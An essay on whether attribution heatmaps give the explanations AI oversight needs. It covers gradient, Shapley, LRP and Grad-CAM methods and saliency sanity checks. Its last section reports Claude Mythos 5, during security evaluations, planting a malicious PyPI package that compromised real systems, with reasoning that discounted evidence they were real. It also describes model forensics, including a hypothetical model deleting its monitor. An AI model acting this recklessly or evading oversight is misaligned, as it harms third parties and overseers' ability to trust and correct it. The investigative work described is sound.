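# Are attribution heatmaps explanations in the sense that oversight needs?

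## Heatmaps, explanations and oversight

An attribution method takes a machine-learning model and one of its outputs, and scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to that output. Software usually draws these scores as colours over the image or text, as a heatmap. In work on images, "saliency map" usually means the same thing. Engineers use heatmaps to look for faults in image classifiers. People who work on AI safety want to use them for the harder task of finding out whether a model behaves as its developers intended and, if it doesn't, why.

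In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to sort hand X-rays into bone-age categories. They added a small text tag, "MGH", to the training images of every patient who had not reached puberty. Tags like this mark the hospital an X-ray came from and have no bearing on bone age. But in those training images the tag revealed the correct category, so a network can learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. When the researchers computed heatmaps for tagged X-rays, the heatmaps highlighted the tag.

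Somebody responsible for approving such a network would probably conclude from that picture that the network is using the tag and would have answered differently without it. They would probably also conclude that it has learned little about bones, will fail at a hospital that prints no tags, and should not be deployed. They would be right about the central point, that the network uses the tag. The researchers had separate evidence for this, because they had added the tag to other X-rays and measured how often the prediction switched to "pre-puberty".

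The heatmap contains only one number per pixel, so none of those conclusions is in it. In the simplest method the researchers tried, the number is the rate at which the network's score for a category changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. High numbers on the tag mean that, for this network and this image, small changes to the tag's pixels would move the score more than small changes elsewhere. Deleting the tag is a large change, so the heatmap alone doesn't show that the network would have answered differently without it. Showing that the network relies on tags in general would require more images. Whether it has learned anything about bones depends on the parts of the image that are dark in the heatmap, where a low number may mean only that a slight change in brightness makes little difference to the score.

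### Terms

A model here is a trained system that turns an input into numbers. An input feature is one of the parts into which an attribution method divides the input, such as a pixel, a word or word fragment, or a column in a table of patient data. Most models compute many numbers at once, such as a score for each category or each possible next word. An attribution method works on one of these numbers, called the target output. An attribution score is a number for how much one input feature, or one internal component of the model, contributed to the target output according to the method's own rule. A heatmap is a set of attribution scores drawn as colours over an image or a text.

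Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put this in symbols. The model is a function *f*, the input *x* has *d* features, and *f*(*x*) is the score for one chosen category. An attribution is a list of *d* numbers, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, one for each feature. The notation makes clear that somebody has to choose the category first, which the finished heatmap doesn't show. One X-ray therefore has as many heatmaps as the network has categories, and the map for "pre-puberty" may differ from the map for an older age group.

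Methods that trace an output back to the training data are also called attribution. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate attribution to input features, to internal components and to training examples, and argue that all three rest on similar mathematics. But they give an overseer different information. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses the example of a zebra. A heatmap might highlight the stripes without showing whether the model learned stripes from zebras or from unrelated patterns, while training-data attribution might identify an influential training image without showing which region of it mattered. For the hand X-ray, training-data attribution would return a ranking of other X-rays. It traces where a habit came from, which is not the subject here. Attribution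 to internal components is part of the subject, since it scores parts of the model as the model produces its output.

An overseer is a person, team or automated auditor responsible for finding and judging misaligned behaviour in a model. Misaligned behaviour pursues aims, or takes liberties, that the model's developers and users did not intend. A bone-age classifier hardly has aims, and its reliance on a tag is a milder, less typical case than a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program. The X-ray example is still useful because the researchers planted the fault themselves and so know what a correct account of the network's behaviour has to include.

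### Description, evidence and explanation

A heatmap might describe a computation, provide evidence for a hypothesis, or explain what the model did. These roles have different standards, but people who argue about heatmaps often switch between them without noticing.

As a description, the X-ray heatmap is about as secure as anything in the field. It reports the numbers that a particular rule produces for a particular network, image and category, and anyone with the network can rerun the calculation to check them. What the numbers mean depends on the rule, and Sarpong and Commey argue that every rule makes assumptions, which researchers should publish along with the map. But a description can be true and well supported and still explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of an entry in a bird guidebook, which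 may describe a species' appearance accurately without explaining how the species came to look that way.

Evidence has to do more than be accurate. It has to be likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Take the hypothesis that the network relies on the tag. How far a glowing tag should move an overseer depends on a ratio:

probability that the tag lights up if the network relies on it ÷ probability that the tag lights up if the network does not

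The overseer multiplies her prior odds on the hypothesis by this ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that the heatmap highlights the tag in nine out of ten networks that rely on it and in six out of ten that ignore it. The ratio is then 1.5, so an overseer who started at even odds ends at 60 per cent, a small gain even though the heatmap looks conclusive.

The denominator of the ratio is easy to forget because an overseer usually has only one network, without a matching network that ignores the tag for comparison. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps also tended to mark the tag in networks that did not rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports a more hopeful result. It measures how much post-hoc explanation methods, the wider family that includes heatmaps, reveal about whether a model depends on a spurious signal, and finds that they carry a significant amount of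 information. A spurious signal is an input feature that predicts the right answer in training but has no real connection to the task. The two results are compatible because a map can carry information that a viewer misses or reads too confidently.

However, good evidence doesn't have to explain anything. A falling barometer is an excellent sign that a storm is coming, but it isn't part of the reason for it.

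The usual starting point is that an explanation answers a why-question. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, takes this definition from philosophy in a survey that also covers psychology and cognitive science, and Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, adopts it as a first approximation. Miller argues that extracting the causes of a decision and displaying them to a person is causal attribution, not explanation, though the person may be able to build an explanation from the display. He was writing about displays of causal chains, and it is not obvious that a heatmap shows causes at all. Sarpong and Commey hold that most attribution methods measure association relative to a chosen reference, and reveal causes only under extra assumptions that researchers seldom state.

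Much of the technical literature overlooked these distinctions. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) defined a heatmap as "an explanation of the model's decision" for a particular input, which makes heatmaps explanations by definition. But according to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), different methods give inconsistent scores for the same model and input, and researchers have not agreed on what would make an explanation correct. If every heatmap is an explanation, then one prediction has several conflicting explanations and no agreed way to choose among them.

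A heatmap can also lead to an explanation without being one. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. Suppose a heatmap highlights the tag, and she becomes suspicious and runs the same X-rays again with the tags painted out. If the diagnoses change, she can explain them, but her explanation rests on this experiment, which she ran because of the heatmap.

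Philosophers disagree about what an answer to a why-question must contain. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out James Woodward's causal account, on which an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed under an intervention, meaning a change to one thing while the rest stays fixed. On the contrastive account, which Miller favours, an explanation shows why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative, called the foil. On an interest-relative account such as Bas van Fraassen's, whether something explains depends on what the audience wants to know and what it counts as a relevant answer.

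These accounts of explanation have different requirements in the case of the hand X-ray. Under the causal account, the overseer wants to know what the network would do with the same hand and no tag. Under the contrastive account, a question about the image is incomplete until somebody specifies whether they are asking why the network answered "pre-puberty" rather than the next age group up, or rather than "adult". And if explanation is relative to interests, a radiologist and a safety auditor could study the same heatmap and only one of them might get an explanation from it.

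### The argument against heatmaps

The doubt about heatmaps can take the form of a short argument:

1. Overseers need answers to certain questions about a model's behaviour.
2. The result of a method explains, for the purposes of oversight, only if it answers one of those questions or supplies a necessary part of the answer.
3. Attribution scores neither answer those questions nor supply a necessary part of the answers.
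4. So attribution scores are not explanations in the sense that oversight needs.

The fourth step follows from the first three. This conclusion is compatible with heatmaps being accurate descriptions and useful evidence, and even with their explaining something to people other than an overseer asking an overseer's questions. A "necessary part" of an answer is any information the answer would be incomplete without, whatever its source. The heatmap can therefore have supplied a necessary part even if the engineer could have discovered the tag another way.

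Whether Premise 1 holds depends on what kind of question overseers need answered. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) holds that standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain their origins, and that looking inside models is valuable because it lets people answer why-questions. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to want more than test results: a finite set of behavioural tests can leave open whether a model is aligned, since the model may behave differently under conditions the tests did not cover. A sceptic could reply that many overseers only have to decide whether to release a model or shut it down, and that a warning may be enough for that, even if it doesn't identify the cause of the problem. If the sceptic is right, heatmaps might serve oversight well without explaining anything, and the argument would be sound but of little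 practical interest.

A critic could argue that Premise 2 is too strict. Räz argues that a request for a fact partly responsible for an output is already a request for a partial explanation, even when it isn't a why-question. The presence of the tag could be such a fact. The words "necessary part" allow some partial explanations, but a critic could say they should allow more. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) reviews causal, mechanistic, statistical and pragmatic theories and suggests that different types of explanation may be best for different goals, which casts doubt on any single test.

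Overseers' needs determine which questions to ask, but whether attribution scores answer them is a matter of fact. Others will object to tying explanation to anybody's needs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the mild claim that our interests determine which question we are asking from the much stronger claim that they also determine whether a given answer explains. Premise 2 requires only the mild claim, which is compatible with traditional theories of explanation.

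Premise 3 is the most open to challenge because it is so general. A single attribution method that answers one of the overseer's questions would refute it, and there are several candidates. Zhang and colleagues describe an early method that covers patches of an image with grey squares and measures how the prediction changes, which looks a lot like an intervention. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes heatmaps that address "why this prediction?" from heatmaps that address why the model chose one class over another, so at least some methods include a foil. Scores for a model's internal components might identify something closer to a concept than a patch of pixels is. A defender of premise 3 has to either show that none of these methods answers an overseer's question, or restrict the premise to particular methods and questions and accept a conclusion with the same restrictions.

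## How attribution methods compute their scores

Premise 3 is a claim about attribution scores in general, so testing it requires knowing what the scores are. The methods in common use fall into a few families, which can give different numbers for the same model and input. A model that only multiplies its two inputs is enough to show this:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ × *x*₂

At the input (2, 3), the output is 6. Neither input has any effect without the other, so there is no obvious way to divide the 6 between them. Real networks contain many such interactions. For instance, a model that classifies film reviews has to treat "good" differently when "not" comes before it.

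### Gradients

The simplest score is the rate of change from the X-ray example, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed as a derivative:

score of pixel *i* = |∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*|

For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of a pixel's three values. They reasoned that in a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the derivatives are that function's weights. A pixel therefore scores high if a small change to it would change the category's score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winning system, which, unlike theirs, was trained on marked object locations.

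For the product, the derivative with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂, and the derivative with respect to *x*₂ is *x*₁, so the gradient at (2, 3) is (3, 2). If *x*₁ rose from 2 to 2.01, the output would rise by 0.03. The two numbers in the gradient are rates of change, and they need not add up to the output.

The gradient can be zero for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, even though setting the input to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Similarly, a network could rely on a hospital tag in an X-ray and still have a gradient of zero there, if its confidence is already at its maximum and fading the tag slightly would not change the output.

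Several methods modify the gradient. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input, which removes speckle from the map. Guided backpropagation discards negative values at each layer as it passes the gradient back through the network, which produces crisp, attractive pictures.

Another modification multiplies each derivative by the input itself:

score of feature *i* = *xᵢ* × ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, observed that this improves the maps substantially, and that the result estimates how much the output would change if the feature went to zero. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the feature goes to zero. For the product, the scores are (6, 6). Each score happens to be exactly right on its own, since setting either input to zero reduces the output from 6 to 0. But the scores add up to 12, twice the output,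 because each counts the whole interaction.

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT as an improvement on gradient times input. It compares the activity of every unit in the network with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. With a reference of (0, 0), their rule for products gives (3, 3). They tested DeepLIFT on a network that classified DNA sequences as positive only if two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, appeared together. In the sequence they display, DeepLIFT gave both patterns high scores, but gradient times input missed GATA, so someone relying on it would have overlooked half of what the network had to detect.

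### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with flat regions by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline *x*′, a reference input that stands for the absence of everything. They suggest a black image for vision models. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradient on the way:

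score of feature *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × average of ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* along the line from *x*′ to *x*

For the product with baseline (0, 0), the line passes through the points (2α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to *x*₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 3. The derivative with respect to *x*₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying by 3 gives 3. This time the scores, (3, 3), add up to the output. Each score is the part of the output's rise from 0 to 6 that is due to that feature when both features grow in proportion. Economists already had the same formula, called Aumann–Shapley, for dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants. On a real network, computing the average takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

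Shapley values also come from economics, where they divide the earnings of a team among its members. Several groups had applied them to models before Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this work together with other methods under the name SHAP. The features join the model one at a time, in every possible order, and each feature's score is the average change in output when it joins. In symbols, with *v*(*S*) for the output when only the features in the set *S* are present and *d* for the number of features:

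φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* in a random ordering of the features.

The product's two inputs can be added in only two orders. Adding *x*₁ first leaves the output at 0, and adding *x*₂ then raises it to 6, so *x*₂ is credited with 6. In the other order, *x*₁ is credited with 6. Averaging over the two orders gives (3, 3).

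The number of sets doubles with every added feature, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, so software uses a sample of them. A harder problem is that a network can't leave a pixel out, so something has to fill the gap. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the model's expected output given the features that are present, but their software usually approximates this by filling the gaps with values from other data, as if the features were independent. The approximation matches the definition only when the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels rarely are.

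Lundberg and Lee also proved that, once "absent" is defined, Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must account for the whole output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. This is a strong argument for Shapley values if all three conditions seem right.

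Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the product, but not on every function. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). The first input is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input, so integrated gradients assigns it all the credit, (1, 0). Shapley values split the credit equally, (½, ½), because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

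### Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, started at the output and worked backwards. The output unit gets a relevance equal to the model's output. It passes this relevance to the units that feed it, they pass theirs to the layer below, and the total stays the same until it reaches the pixels. The usual rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed:

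relevance passed to input *i* = relevance of the unit × (*aᵢwᵢ* ÷ sum of all the *aw*)

Here *aᵢ* is the activity of input *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight on its connection. A neuron with inputs (1, 2) and weights (3, −1) has weighted inputs 3 and −2, which sum to 1. If the neuron has relevance 1, the first input receives a score of 3 and the second a score of −2. A positive score counts as evidence for the category and a negative score as evidence against it.

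The shares can be much larger than the amount to be divided. If the second weight were −1.45, the weighted inputs would be 3 and −2.9, which sum to 0.1. A relevance of 1 from the layer above would then split into 30 and −29. Practical versions of the rule add a small constant to the sum to limit the size of the shares.

Bach and colleagues stated that keeping the total constant doesn't determine the scores. They describe another rule that also preserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel could count as evidence against the prediction. They chose the proportional rule because they found its results more plausible. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that, for networks built from simple piecewise-linear units, the proportional rule is equivalent to gradient times input, provided the calculation includes the constant terms that units add to their sums. For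 the neuron above, multiplying the gradient (3, −1) by the inputs (1, 2) gives (3, −2), matching the rule's scores. The rule doesn't apply to *x*₁ × *x*₂, because it divides weighted sums and this function multiplies its inputs.

Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. It is meant for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The last convolutional layer of such a network holds a stack of coarse grids, and each grid records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM* (2016), weight each grid by its average gradient and add the grids together:

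weight of grid *k* = average over all positions of ∂*f*/∂*Aₖ*

score of a position = sum over *k* of (weight of grid *k* × *Aₖ* at that position), or 0 if the sum is negative

Suppose Grad-CAM gives two grids weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A position where their activities are 4 and 5 scores 2 − 1 = 1. A position where they are 1 and 5 scores −0.5, which Grad-CAM replaces with 0, so evidence against the category disappears from the map. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which is why the maps look like soft blobs. In Selvaraju and colleagues' user studies, the maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. But averaging the gradient over the whole grid loses information about where the gradient was high. Sarpong and Commey describe a later variant, HiResCAM, that drops the averaging because it can produce maps that don't reflect the prediction.

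### LIME and deletion

The remaining methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single input. Given an image, LIME divides it into patches, makes copies in which randomly selected patches are each replaced with an average of their surroundings, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which patches were left unchanged, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores.

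With the product there are only four versions to try. The output is 6 with both inputs on and 0 if either is set to zero. A linear fit that weights the four versions equally has coefficients (3, 3) and a constant of −1.5, so it predicts 4.5 for the original input instead of 6. Halving a version's weight for each input switched off changes the definition of "close" but not the model, and the coefficients become (4, 4). Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's standard weights as guesswork and derive the weights that turn its coefficients into Shapley values.

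Deletion, the method with the grey squares, is older and simpler. Zeiler and Fergus used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013):

score of a patch = *f*(original image) − *f*(image with the patch covered)

For the product, with zero as the replacement value, the scores are (6, 6). Each one measures the difference between the model's outputs on two inputs, with no assumption about gradients or paths. The uncertainty is in what the second input represents. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the network's output may fall only because it has never seen anything like the altered picture.

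### Completeness and linearity

Two mathematical properties come up in nearly every comparison of these methods. An attribution method has completeness if the scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ*d* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to a score's size and sign, since it makes each score a portion of a known total. It doesn't determine how to divide that total. For the product, (3, 3), (6, 0) and (100, −94) are all complete because each pair sums to 6. People looking at a heatmap usually can't see whether it is complete, because software rescales the scores before turning them into colours.

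Linearity requires that when a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sum of their scores, and that doubling a model's output doubles its scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of several models that vote on a decision, where the scores for the joint decision should be the weighted sum of the individual models' scores. Adding *x*₁ to the product *x*₁*x*₂ raises the output at (2, 3) from 6 to 8. Integrated gradients gives (3, 3) for the product and (2, 0) for the added term, so the new model's scores are (5, 3).

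| Method | Scores for *x*₁ × *x*₂ at (2, 3) | What one score means | Complete? | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 2) | Rate of change at the input | No | Yes, if it keeps its sign |
| Gradient times input | (6, 6) | Estimated drop if the feature went to zero | Only for linear models | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | (3, 3) | Share of the change along a line from the baseline | Yes | Yes |
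| Shapley values | (3, 3) | Average change when the feature joins | Yes | Yes |
| Relevance propagation | Needs an extra rule | Share of the output passed back | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Not applicable | Weighted activity in one region | No | Not after removing negatives |
| LIME | (3, 3) or (4, 4) | Coefficient in a local linear fit | Only with special weights | Yes, for a plain linear fit |
| Deletion | (6, 6) | Measured drop with the feature replaced | No | Yes |

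Sarpong and Commey say that nearly all these methods satisfy linearity, but that applies only to signed scores. Simonyan and colleagues' maps use the gradients' absolute values, so two models whose gradients cancel would each have a bright map, while the model formed by adding them would have a dark one.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that completeness and linearity nearly determine the scores when a model is nearly linear. Suppose a method has both properties, gives zero to features that never affect the output, and doesn't change its scores sharply when the model changes slightly. Then its scores can differ from gradient times input, measured from the baseline, only by an amount that depends on how curved the model is. On a perfectly linear model, the two are identical. The gap between (6, 6) and (3, 3) for the product therefore comes entirely from the interaction,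 which is where people would most want guidance. Completeness and linearity also have a drawback that matters for questions about what the model would have done otherwise.

Sundararajan and colleagues also wanted two networks that give the same output for every input to get the same scores, however their internals differ. Gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy this, but DeepLIFT and relevance propagation don't. Those two methods may produce different heatmaps for networks that behave identically, because the networks are built differently.

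### Language models

Language models complicate attribution because they work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and because they produce an answer one token at a time.

Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient methods score every number in the list, and software usually adds these scores up to get one per token. A gradient measures the effect of a slight change, which in an image makes a pixel a little brighter but in an embedding produces a point between words that no user could type. The straight line in integrated gradients also passes through such points. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest starting the line from a baseline embedding of zeros. *The Explanation Game* (2019) mentions an empty string as another possible baseline for models that classify the sentiment of a text. Deleting tokens avoids these in-between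 points but may leave an ungrammatical sentence.

Text classifiers have a fixed list of categories, and attribution works for them much as it does for images. *What is relevant in a text document?* applied relevance propagation to such classifiers and obtained one score per input variable for each category. A model that writes text has a new target output for every token. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 500, there are 500 heatmaps. The first covers the 1,000 prompt tokens, and the last also covers the 499 answer tokens already written. The heatmaps contain 624,750 scores in total.

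One way to reduce the number of maps is to choose a single target for the entire answer, such as the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. With a linear method, the map for the sum is the sum of the maps. This map shows which tokens made the exact wording likely, but an overseer usually cares about something that many different wordings would share, such as a refusal or a lie. The sum also hides how the answer developed. If the model makes a false claim in its second sentence and defends it in the next ten, the later maps may mostly highlight that second sentence. The part of the prompt that led to the false claim could be prominent in only a handful of the 500 maps.

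Modern language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens by a mechanism called attention. Each token takes a weighted average of information from other tokens, and the model computes new weights for every text. These weights are easy to draw as a heatmap because the model has already calculated them. Sarpong and Commey summarise the main objection, which is that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction, so the weights don't reliably show what the prediction depended on.

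Attention also multiplies weights by information, and both depend on the input, as in *x*₁ × *x*₂. The original rule for relevance propagation doesn't cover such products, so researchers had to decide how to divide a product's relevance between its factors. The versions for transformers pass relevance back through every layer, including the attention layers, and keep the total the same at each one.

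In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compare their own technique with gradient times input, integrated gradients and three recent methods called AttnLRP, GIM and RelP. They describe all three recent methods as gradient times input with manual changes to how gradients flow back through the parts of a transformer. Much of the field is thus still refining the gradient times input formula from 2016. Arora and colleagues mostly score components inside the model instead of words in the prompt. They warn that gradients take little compute but may miss the computations that cause an output. Shapley values are also still in use, for example in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025).

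### How far the methods disagree

On the product, the methods give *x*₁ scores from 3 to 6, and only some of them score the two inputs equally. Scores also differ between methods on larger models. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues, who applied six methods to four tasks and compared how the methods ranked the features of the same input. The median rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

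Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution methods can disagree and all be correct, because each measures something slightly different. They conclude that we can learn about the model from a disagreement only if the methods use the same baseline, path and way of removing features. The choice of baseline alone can change the scores considerably.

This defence is mathematically correct. The scores (6, 6) and (3, 3) are both true of the product, since the first gives the effect of removing each input by itself and the second divides the total between the inputs. But the defence is less reassuring for somebody who has one heatmap and wants to know whether a network uses a hospital tag, which isn't a question about gradients or averages over orderings. If the tag ranks first under one method and twentieth under another, she has to work out which of the two technical questions is closer to hers,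 and the heatmaps don't show that.

### Randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the network at all. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. If a heatmap described what the network had learned, it should have changed beyond recognition by the time all the weights were random.

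Randomising the network changed the heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM. It barely changed those from guided backpropagation, or from a combination of it with Grad-CAM, even when the entire network was random. Such a heatmap is as likely to appear if the network learned nothing as if it learned to recognise birds, so it gives an overseer no evidence about which happened. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

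With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird in one test image remained visible after several rounds of scrambling the network's weights. But the signs of the scores changed almost immediately, and the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero when signs were included. A heatmap that shows only the size of the scores hides this change. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, or by its difference from a baseline. In a picture of a white digit on black, every background pixel is zero and so gets a score of zero whatever the weights are. With random weights, the digit's pixels get random positive and negative scores, so the digit stands out even though the network has learned nothing about digits.

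In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so networks could succeed only by memorising which image had which label. These networks reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images and did no better than chance on new ones. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake the integrated-gradients maps for legitimate ones.

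Later work partly confirmed and partly challenged these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified produced different maps when the weights were randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome of the tests depends on the images. The study used pictures built to contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the object the network had learned to name and looked different from the maps of a random network.

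This is a fair criticism of using the 2018 tests to rank methods. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, almost any map will outline that object, so any difference will be small. But the criticism doesn't apply to the maps that stayed the same on ordinary photographs. A viewer still can't tell from those maps whether the network has learned anything.

Researchers still use the tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight-scrambling test to a new image model and found that its maps changed considerably, though they appeared to change less by one measure of similarity than by another. Sarpong and Commey treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. A map that passes does respond to the weights, but it can still highlight the wrong pixels.

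## The questions an overseer needs answered

Premise 1 refers to "certain questions" without listing them, and someone who wrote the list in the abstract could bias it for or against heatmaps. It is fairer to base the list on what investigators had to find out, when a model did something harmful or suspicious, before deciding what to do.

### The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tests new models with capture-the-flag exercises. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a test network to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

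A model called Claude Mythos 5 carried out the most elaborate break-in. In the fictional company's files, it found instructions for new staff to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the target to install it. After many failed attempts to get an email address that PyPI would accept, it found a free provider, registered an account and uploaded the package. Fifteen real systems ran it. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database.

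Models like this one write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and investigators can read it. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet it could reach was simulated. Anthropic largely accepted this account in its report of 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

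In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that judged the behaviour misaligned. It described two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic changed its verdict because it had learned more about why the models acted as they did. It had also found a fourth incident by then, but considered that one no more severe than the others.

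Separate copies of Mythos 5 reviewed each result the original had received from the network, one at a time and out of context, and classified 79 per cent as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled such evidence as real only three times, in about 1 per cent of its actions. Some of the gap is expected because the copies hadn't been given the assurance that there was no internet access. But their classifications show that the model could identify the evidence as real.

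Anthropic also edited the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote, did and received in reply. Researchers took the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package and changed the preceding output to make the internet look more plainly real, for example by adding certificate information. They then had the model continue from there many times. The edits raised the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it acted outside the test network in about 45 per cent of continuations with or without the edits. If the attack had depended on the model's belief that it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

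This inference is weak because the edits may have changed what the model wrote more than what it believed. When the researchers followed such edits by asking the model whether it might be affecting real people or systems, only 17 per cent of its answers acknowledged a real impact, against 10 per cent without the edits, and the error bars overlap. The model's behaviour did change when its targets were real, but only once the evidence left no room for doubt. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

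Anthropic conceded that its claims in July about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tool's output contained a signal that the environment was real. The tool can make things up, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model's written reasoning differed from its internal state.

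### Model forensics

Some researchers call this kind of inquiry model forensics, or model incrimination. Its purpose is to establish why a model did something bad after it has been caught. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was only trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures. The essay calls a bad action misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent and did it anyway, and a mistake if the model caused harm without realising.

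The essay also lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more ordinary explanation. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after researchers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked like deception to protect the company, but closer inspection showed that the model had taken the material for an attempt to hijack it with planted text, which it had been trained to ignore.

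*Model Incrimination* reduces the method to two steps. Investigators read the chain of thought to collect hypotheses about what drove the behaviour, then test them by changing the model's environment and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The researchers practised on six environments in which model agents did something concerning. Since nobody knows the true reasons for the behaviour, they relied on agreement between independent experiments.

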